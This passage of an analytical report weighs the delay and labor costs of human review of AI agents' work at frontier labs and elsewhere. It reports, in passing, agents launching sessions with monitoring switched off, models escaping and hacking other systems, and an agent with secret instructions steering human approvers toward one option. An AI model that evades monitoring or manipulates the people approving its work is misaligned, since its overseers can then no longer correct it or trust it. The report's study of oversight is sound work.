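By this test, OpenAI's team seems partly concerned with delay, since most of its remaining human review happens after the merge. It would seem more concerned with labor if people now read only a small sample, but the published accounts don't include figures on how much they read. The choices made by the firm that He and colleagues studied are consistent with either concern.

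When Anthropic launched auto mode, it already described the problem as people being unable to walk away. The 1,053-person study appeared only later, with the decision to make auto mode the default. The study may well have convinced the company that the change was safe enough, but the company already wanted to stop interrupting people.

Better evidence would need records of when the agent stopped for each approval, when somebody opened the request, when the answer came, and what the agent and its user did in the meantime. Planted faults, like the ones in Anthropic's study but in people's own projects, would show how much reviewers were catching before anyone removed the approval step.

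An experiment could separate the effects of waiting time and reviewer hours more directly. A company could give randomly chosen teams reviewers who respond within minutes but spend as long as before reading each change. If those teams stop asking to remove the approval requirement, the delay was the problem. If they keep asking, the company could reduce reading time for another group while keeping the wait the same, for instance by having agents submit smaller changes and holding each decision until the usual time.

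## Human review of AI research inside the leading labs

Waiting for human review should do the most harm to the companies that build the agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals compete closely, and each uses its newest models to help build the next ones, so a week lost on one model can also delay its successors. If any companies drop human review because of the delay, these should be among them.

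People at these labs check agents' work by reading records of it or the code the agents wrote. Senior staff also approve a small number of large decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. Checking agents' work thoroughly would take an enormous number of reviewer hours, though much of this checking doesn't delay other work. A great deal of work may have to wait for a release to be approved, even though the approval itself takes little of anyone's time.

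### Fifty transcripts a week

An agent's transcript is the record of what it wrote and did during a session. Pistillo and colleagues combined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with its report on the pace of AI development and found that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50.

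Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer from this that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which would mean that people read about one in every one to two million. These figures cover only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per transcript, works 40 hours a week and costs $100 an hour.

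| What people read | Transcripts per week | Full-time reviewers | Wages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present sample | 50 | 0.1 | $22,000 |
| Every flagged transcript | 100,000 | 208 | $43 million |
| Every transcript | 50 to 100 million | 104,000 to 208,000 | $22 to $43 billion |

The labor required is enough by itself to rule out reading every transcript. Even at ten seconds each, the job would take 3,500 to 7,000 people, and they could hardly understand a transcript in that time.

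Five minutes to read a flagged transcript is a guess, but a plausible one. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. If they produced all of these transcripts, the average transcript covers only three to six minutes of an agent's work. Flagged transcripts may be longer and harder to judge. At 30 minutes each, reading all the flagged ones would require 1,250 people and cost $260 million a year.

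Reading every flagged transcript is expensive but possible. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, 72 researchers would use about $43 million of AI over 250 working days, as much as the 208 reviewers would cost.

Anthropic probably reads so few flagged transcripts because it thinks most flags are not worth a person's time. Delay can't be the reason, since the agents don't wait for these reviews. If one flag in a thousand showed serious misbehavior, reading them all would cost about $8,300 per serious case, and the AI filter might have passed many of those cases to a person anyway.

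It is unclear how many serious cases the filter misses. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarizing and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Monitoring also has gaps. For example, OpenAI's agents have launched sessions with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI seems to send a larger share of sessions to human reviewers than Anthropic does. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review. If Anthropic escalated at the 0.01% rate, its staff would read 5,000 to 10,000 transcripts a week, which would take 10 to 21 reviewers.

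These staffing figures will all soon change. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), and 5.7 by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. That is an 84% rise in about three months. If the number of transcripts Anthropic flags grew at the same rate for a year, reading them all would take about 2,400 people instead of 208.

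### Who reads the research code

Code that agents write for experiments and training may be more important to review than their transcripts, because a flaw in the code can end up in the next model. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day allows a rough estimate of the review labor. If an agent workday is eight hours of agent work, and every 30 minutes of work takes 15 minutes to read, each researcher would need almost three full-time reviewers.

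OpenAI relies on machines for much of this checking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company spends an extra 20% of computing power on safety monitoring. An extra 20% on the median researcher's $2,400 a day would be $480, enough to pay a reviewer for nearly five hours. In that time, the reviewer could read about a fifth of the work that the researcher's agents do in a day.

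Some of the labs' researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have to ask a second model to read what the first one wrote.

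Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI research code on GitHub from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period.

The share of pull requests that another person reviewed barely changed for ordinary contributors. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use. For those with signs of AI use it was typically 8 percentage points lower, and the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Review fell most for 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, at least 300 in some quarter. People had reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, and later they reviewed fewer than 30%. (Among repositories active throughout the study, the figure was about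 40%.)

By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention. But with 2.83 times as much code and 46% as many comments per line, reviewers were writing about 1.3 times as many comments in total. For contributors who used AI, the same calculation gives about 1.1 times. These estimates are rough because they combine a median with a pooled rate, but they are consistent with reviewers spreading a fairly fixed amount of attention over about three times as much code, as the reviewer-hours view predicts.

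Public projects differ from the labs, which have more money for reviewers and more reason to hurry. The study also detects only AI use that leaves a trace, so some of the "non-AI" code probably came from agents.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that takes few reviewer hours. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, auditing 17 projects chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No lab has tried this yet.

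### Is waiting for people slowing Anthropic down?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

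The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the idea that human approval will soon halt AI research. Anthropic's research sped up with people still making the large decisions, even though its sessions may sit idle most of the time waiting for people.

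By Amdahl's law, the time spent on human decisions limits how much research speeds up when everything else gets faster. If a fixed amount of research used to take 100 days and now takes 50, and human decisions took 5 days in both cases, everything else must become 2.25 times as fast to halve the total again. If human decisions took 20 days in both cases, everything else must become six times as fast. METR's expectation of "no bottleneck" is therefore plausible if human decisions took only a small share of the time to begin with.

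Computing power may be a tighter limit than people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Taking this into account, Tadepalli reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The argument uses a model in which

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

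This formula also gives a rough value for reviewer hours. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on review and AI takes over all of it, research labor rises by 11%. With the same computing power, progress then speeds up by only 6%. A lab in a close race might still want that 6%, but it is much smaller than the ninefold gain in the half-hour task example.

### Approving a training run or a release

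For large decisions, waiting can cost far more than the reviewers' time. Suppose ten senior people each spend a full day deciding whether to release a model, and the process takes a week. At $100 an hour, their labor costs $8,000. If the model would earn $1 million a day, the delay costs $7 million, or 875 times as much. Even if the reviewers were paid ten times that wage, the delay would cost about 88 times as much as their labor.

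As with the half-hour task, the delay from review matters more as agents get faster. A lab that needs nine weeks to build an improved model and one week to approve it can shorten the cycle by 10% if it drops the approval. If agents cut the nine weeks to nine days, dropping the seven-day approval would shorten the cycle by 44%.

Bodkin and colleagues note that labs use their frontier models internally before releasing them to the public. A slow decision about public release therefore delays customers' access and the lab's revenue, but researchers can already be using the model to build its successor. Waiting for approval to use a model internally, or to start a large training run, can delay the research itself.

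Labs have delegated decision-making to AI less than any other part of AI research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior staff, such as chief executives and chief scientists, and safety and security committees still make these decisions at the leading labs. OpenAI wrote in September that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

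Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people set only the overall direction. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

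A lab could also lose most of the benefit of human approval without delegating anything, if its reviewers approve whatever an AI agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an agent had secret instructions to favor a particular option, and the people it advised chose that option 86% of the time. (With two options, chance alone would give 50%.) Such approvals can take minutes, so the delay would nearly vanish even though the lab still required human approval.

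There is also evidence that labs accept delay. Albergotti (2026) writes in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI slowed its frontier model work in August because of safety concerns, after its models had escaped into the real world and hacked other systems.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that such a review can take little labor but a long time. Bot Mutiny puts the staff at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks that is 1,100 hours, or $110,000 at $100 an hour. As part of the same project, METR examined Anthropic's claims about the risks from models it had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, 16 weeks after that date. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

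Nothing waited for METR's verdict, so the review took reviewers' time but caused no delay. If Anthropic had needed the verdict before using the models, it would have waited nearly four months, about the time it takes for the length of task that models can complete to double. But Anthropic could do little about those models in response to a warning that came 16 weeks late.

More reviewer hours might not have settled sooner whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Two careful readers could look at the same numbers and disagree about whether the speedup had reached two.

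### Why the labs say they keep people

One reason for human review is that agents still fail often, and not always where people expect. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Dropping review of training-run checks would therefore save time at a modest risk, but dropping it for inference code would let through a lot of bad work unless tests or other agents caught it. The heaviest users were spending $23,000 a day on agents, so failed attempts are expensive even before anyone reads them.

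This reason for human review will weaken as agents improve, but the labs have another that does not depend on average success rates. OpenAI has warned that self-improving AI could leave people without practical control over AI development because they could no longer follow the research. Anthropic fears that a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors. Either problem could get worse as agents become more capable, since people would have less reason to look closely.

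Public statements like these are easy to make, and some critics doubt them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. Records of which decisions a lab leaves to people, and how often those people say no, would be better evidence than either statement.

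### When delay is worth having

Many people think slower decisions are a gain in AI research, although this report has so far counted them as a loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing the development of frontier models, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on the same subject in July. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. The argument is that delay gives safety research, laws and outside scrutiny more time to catch up with what the models can do.

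If that is right, delay hurts the lab but benefits the public. Suppose a one-week approval costs a lab $7 million in lost revenue and is worth $10 million to everyone else. Society as a whole is $3 million better off if the lab waits, but the lab still saves $7 million by dropping the approval, so the public benefit does not reduce its incentive to drop it.

Much of the lab's loss may come from rivals getting ahead. If $5 million of the $7 million is business lost to competitors who don't wait, a rule that makes every lab wait a week would reduce the loss to $2 million. This is one reason a lab might sincerely ask for a rule it would not follow alone. Such a rule works only if it covers the serious competitors, including those in other countries.

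Delay can also harm the public. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and build defenses against dangerous AI. Waiting for approval delays this work along with everything else, unless reviewers prioritize it. A long wait before public release may barely slow the research if the lab is already using the model internally.

Slow review is an unreliable way to slow a lab, because the wait depends on who is on vacation and how many requests came in that week, and the lab can shorten it at any time by having reviewers read less. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of computing power favors regulation that limits how much of it labs use for research. By the formula above, a lab that doubled its research labor with a fixed amount of computing power would progress about 1.46 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. Such a limit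 would slow research without requiring reviewers to take longer than they need to judge each result.

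## What each remedy does to delay and to labor

Companies have options besides keeping or dropping review, and because these remedies affect the two costs differently, they can help test the three views. After-the-fact review removes the wait, but reviewers still have to read the work. If delay causes the pressure to drop review, this remedy should end that pressure. If reviewer hours cause it, the pressure should not ease. If a shortage of reviewers causes both costs, the wait should disappear but reviewers should stay overloaded, and some of the later reading may never happen.

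The table compares each remedy with having one person read every change before it takes effect.

| Remedy | Queue wait | Reviewer hours | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Shorter | Same reading, more paid idle time | About the same, fewer while newcomers learn |
| Reserved reviewer time | Shorter | Same reading, less time for other work | About the same |
| After-the-fact review with reversal | No longer holds up the change | Same, if the reading happens | About the same, but only after the fault is live |
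| Reading a random sample | None for unread changes | Falls to the share read | Most repeated faults, few single ones |
| Sending only risky work to people | None for most changes, shorter for the rest | Much lower | Most serious faults, if the risk score is good |
| AI reviewers | Minutes if the AI's approval is enough | None if it is enough, otherwise uncertain | Many ordinary bugs, fewer faults that depend on context |

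### More reviewers and reserved time

Reserving more time for review adds capacity, as hiring does, but uses people the company already employs. In the earlier example, engineers who set aside an hour a day for review and filled 93.75% of it took about four working days to return a verdict. If they set aside a second hour, a verdict would take about 28 minutes of review time by the queueing formula, so it would usually arrive within a day. They would still read for only 56 minutes a day, and the rest of the two hours would be slack.

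Developers seem to find it useful to allocate more time for review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed 2,590 people, and 34% of those asked had begun to do this. It tied for first place among eight ways of managing attention. Assigning more people or hours was less popular. Of those who had seen their organization do it, roughly a third ranked it among the two most helpful measures. About two thirds chose a rule that authors check their own work before requesting review, which moves some of the labor from the reviewer to the author.

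### Merging first and reading later

Many developers would like to stop waiting without giving up review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes their frustration at waiting hours or days for approval of a one-line formatting fix. Of the 39 industry developers in its survey, 64% thought committing first and reviewing later could speed up their work, as did 48% of the open-source developers. More than 90% of each group considered code review valuable. These answers fit the view that delay is the problem, though they predate the rapid growth of agent-written code. Most projects that once reviewed after committing have switched to reviewing first, according to the paper.

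LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler tools, still allows review either before or after a commit. Developers may commit small changes, or changes to parts they own, before anyone reviews them. They must then respond promptly to comments and undo the change if somebody raises a serious concern.

Review postponed until after a commit often doesn't happen. In *Question about post-commit review*, LLVM contributor paulr (2021) explained that commit authors don't have to find a reviewer, that a commit may never be reviewed, and that there is no record of who looked at it unless somebody comments. In the forum thread *How are we doing post-commit review?*, one maintainer rarely does full reviews after a commit because they already have too little time, and another has no time to go through the commit emails. A third used to skim the subject line of every change, which took more than an hour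 a day.

LLVM removed the wait for these changes, and much of the reading stopped because people were short of time. The shortage view predicts this, and it is hard to explain if delay was the only burden. Skipping the reading may have been sensible, since most of the changes were small and came from trusted developers, but the maintainers disagree about that. One very often finds problems in code that has already been merged, while another rarely sees anything worth a comment.

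Google's Chromium browser project had a similar option called TBR, for "to be reviewed". Under the rules in Chromium's *Code Reviews*, the named reviewer still had to read the change afterwards, and developers could not use TBR just because a reviewer was slow. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that developers had used TBR to get around the people responsible for each part of the code. The project ended the practice in March 2021, accepting a longer wait to give those people back control over changes.

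Faults also cost more when review comes late. For the earlier change that saves $10 an hour, skipping a four-hour wait gains $40. Suppose one such change in ten has a fault. If a reviewer finds the fault after four hours, the company breaks even when a fault does $100 of damage an hour. If nobody reviews the change for a week, it breaks even at only about $2.40 an hour. A week's delay is quite possible, because authors have little reason to chase a reviewer once their change is live.

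Rootly, which makes software for managing outages, tries to limit the damage instead. According to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026), the company keeps significant features switched off when it merges them. It turns them on first for its own team, then for a handful of customers, then for 10% of customers and then for everyone. Every pull request has to describe how to undo the change safely. The company regards this gradual release as the real review, so part of the labor moves from reading code to watching how it behaves.

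### Reading a random sample

Reading a random tenth of all changes costs an average of $2.50 per change instead of $25. If people do it afterwards, it delays nothing. The chance of catching a fault depends on how often the fault recurs. If a reviewer reads a share s of the work and the same fault appears in k changes, the chance of reading at least one of them is:

chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − s)^k

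This assumes that the company picks each change independently and that the reader always sees the fault.

| Share read | Fault appears once | 5 times | 10 times | 36 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 84% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 98% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column corresponds to the case where four agents used the wrong date format in 36 changes because of an error in their shared instructions. Reading a tenth of those changes costs about $90 instead of $900 and has a 98% chance of exposing the mistake.

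Because a reader can miss a fault, the formula should use s × q instead of s, where q is the probability that the reader notices it. The chance falls from 98% to 84% if q is 50%, and to 39% if q is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The company also has to pick changes at random, because a reviewer who samples only on Mondays will never see the work of an agent that runs only on Thursdays.

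Sampling may also make people more careful before they submit anything. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more thoroughly.

For a fault that occurs once, the formula gives a chance of only s of catching it. If an agent sends one large payment to the wrong account, a 10% sample misses it nine times out of ten, and finding it the next day may not bring the money back. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a checkpoint after an irreversible step can only document the result. A company that wants people to prevent such errors must have them check every irreversible step beforehand, even if that is slow.

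### Sending only risky work to people

A company can do better than choosing changes to review at random if it can predict which ones are dangerous. Meta has a model for this, called Diff Risk Score. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

Suppose 5 changes in 1,000 would each cause a major bug. Reading the 100 flagged changes costs $2,500 and covers three of the five bugs, or $833 per bug. Reading the other 900 costs $22,500 and covers two, or $11,250 per bug. Herbold assumes a major bug costs $25,000, so even the second group is worth reading if reviewers catch at least 45% of such bugs. But if review also causes $40 of delay per change, the cost rises to $29,250 per bug, and reading the second group costs more than it saves even if reviewers catch every bug. If they did catch every bug, the group would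 be worth reading if labor or delay were the only cost.

Routing also shortens the queue for the changes people still read. A reviewer who gets 30 changes a day and spends 15 minutes on each returns a verdict after 4 hours on average. If routing leaves only the three riskiest changes and each takes an hour to read, the average falls to 1 hour 36 minutes, and daily reading time falls from 7.5 hours to 3.

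Meta's automated system, RADAR, had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote. Developers reverted the changes it merged a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of that difference must come from selection, because RADAR accepts only changes that look safe. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than with human reviewers.

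RADAR treats the two costs differently depending on who wrote the change. For some human-written changes, Meta removes the wait but still reviews them later. Bot-written changes that pass every check merge after a set delay, during which a person may reject them but nobody has to read them. Meta would not add this delay if it cared only about waiting time, so it seems to be saving reviewer hours on its bots' work.

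False alarms can use up the reviewer hours that a monitor saves. Jarmak calculates that a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 10,000 harmless actions in every million. At 15 minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours to check. Jarmak also recommends having people sample the unflagged work, since otherwise nobody learns what the monitor misses.

Routing probably has to be automatic as well. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a team that let developers merge changes with only an AI tool's approval but agreed to ask people about riskier ones. The developers stopped asking within a few weeks, as pressure to deliver grew.

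### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are already common. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the site involve an agent, and OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every internal pull request.

An AI reviewer that takes in 100,000 tokens of code and rereads them in 20 further steps would cost roughly $1.40 at Anthropic's caching prices for Claude Fable 5.2, plus the cost of the text it writes. A human reviewer costs $25 in the running example. Using the AI reviewer saves money only if the person stops reading, and in the two largest studies people mostly kept reading.

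Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the AI reviewer that GitHub introduced for Copilot in February 2025. They compared 689 open-source maintainers who adopted it with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, though some of those comments may have been Copilot's own. For a reviewer reading 24 changes a day, 10% more changes would raise the average time to a verdict from one hour to about 1 hour 26 minutes.

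Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, with a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment. Pull requests from bots had a 21% lower chance. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for instance to update software libraries, so the result is weak evidence about AI agents. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick feedback encourages people to submit more. Submissions from people did jump in the first month, but later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. The maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

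*Level Up!* covers paid developers at one large software company. Of those who used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a change, and 46% had it draft comments and posted the ones they agreed with. In the survey, 68% said that AI had made their reviews faster and 78% that it had made them better. Yet people who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI rather than because AI slows them down. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, so reviewers still have good reason to read the changes themselves.

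It is less clear how much AI review improves agents' code. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a small test on 12 GitHub issues, AI reviewers checked agents' repairs and the agents could then revise them. Four of the 40 completed runs passed hidden tests after review, and the same four had passed before it. OpenAI lets its reviewer miss some faults so that it raises fewer false alarms, since people stop using a tool that raises too many.

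An AI reviewer removes both the wait for a human reviewer and the hours of human review when its approval is enough to merge a change. When a person also has to approve, the change still waits for that person, who may spend any time saved on each change reading more changes.

### When no person has read the work

Reviewers learn how the software works by reading it. When neither the author nor a reviewer has read a change, the first person to read it may be an engineer trying to end an outage. Suppose that happens with one unread change in 50 and the engineer needs two hours to understand it. Skipping the 50 reviews saves $1,250 in wages, and the later reading costs $200. The company still saves $1,050 in labor, but customers wait during those two hours.

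In *Level Up!*, 49% of respondents said that authors are now more often unable to explain their changes, against 26% who said less often. Most (62%) also said review felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code.

The Atomic Object article reports that the AI reviewer was good at catching bugs but never pointed out that somebody had already solved the same problem elsewhere. Developers on this remote team lost track of what their colleagues were doing and found it harder to offer help. Optional review worked better on the author's next team, which was smaller and shared an office. Rootly tries to preserve some of this shared knowledge by having the person who prompted the agent write down why the change is needed, and it forbids AI assistants to write that part.

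### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Most remedies change both delay and labor, so settling the dispute requires an experiment like the one suggested earlier, in which a company sets waiting time and reading time separately.

The company could put reviewers on duty in about 80 teams whose agents do similar work, so that somebody reads each change soon after submission. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get the verdict within 30 minutes. The company would hold the other half's finished verdicts until four hours after submission. Within each half, some teams would have one person read each change for 15 minutes, and the others would have two people read it at the same time. The second reader doubles the total reading time without adding to the delay.

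| Verdict arrives | Readers | Labor per change | Requests to drop review if delay is the driver | If reviewer hours are the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes | One | $25 | Few | Few |
| Within 30 minutes | Two | $50 | Few | Many |
| After 4 hours | One | $25 | Many | Few |
| After 4 hours | Two | $50 | Many | Many |

Each team should supply its own reviewers, because a team that borrows them doesn't give up its own working hours. With 40 teams in each comparison group, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of teams that ask to drop review.

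To test the shortage view, the company could halve reviewers' time in another group and leave both waiting time and reviewer workload uncontrolled. If the view is right, waits and complaints about workload should rise together, and requests to drop review should fall again once reviewers get their time back.

The company should record who makes each request, since authors bear most of the delay and reviewers do most of the labor. It should also count less obvious ways of bypassing review, such as approvals given within seconds or "urgent" exceptions. Planting faults would also be useful, because two reviewers may catch more of them than one would, and this may make the team value review more.

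Each group should include teams with independent tasks and teams whose tasks build on one another. If only the teams with dependent tasks object to the four-hour wait, parallel work does make delay harmless for the teams with independent tasks.
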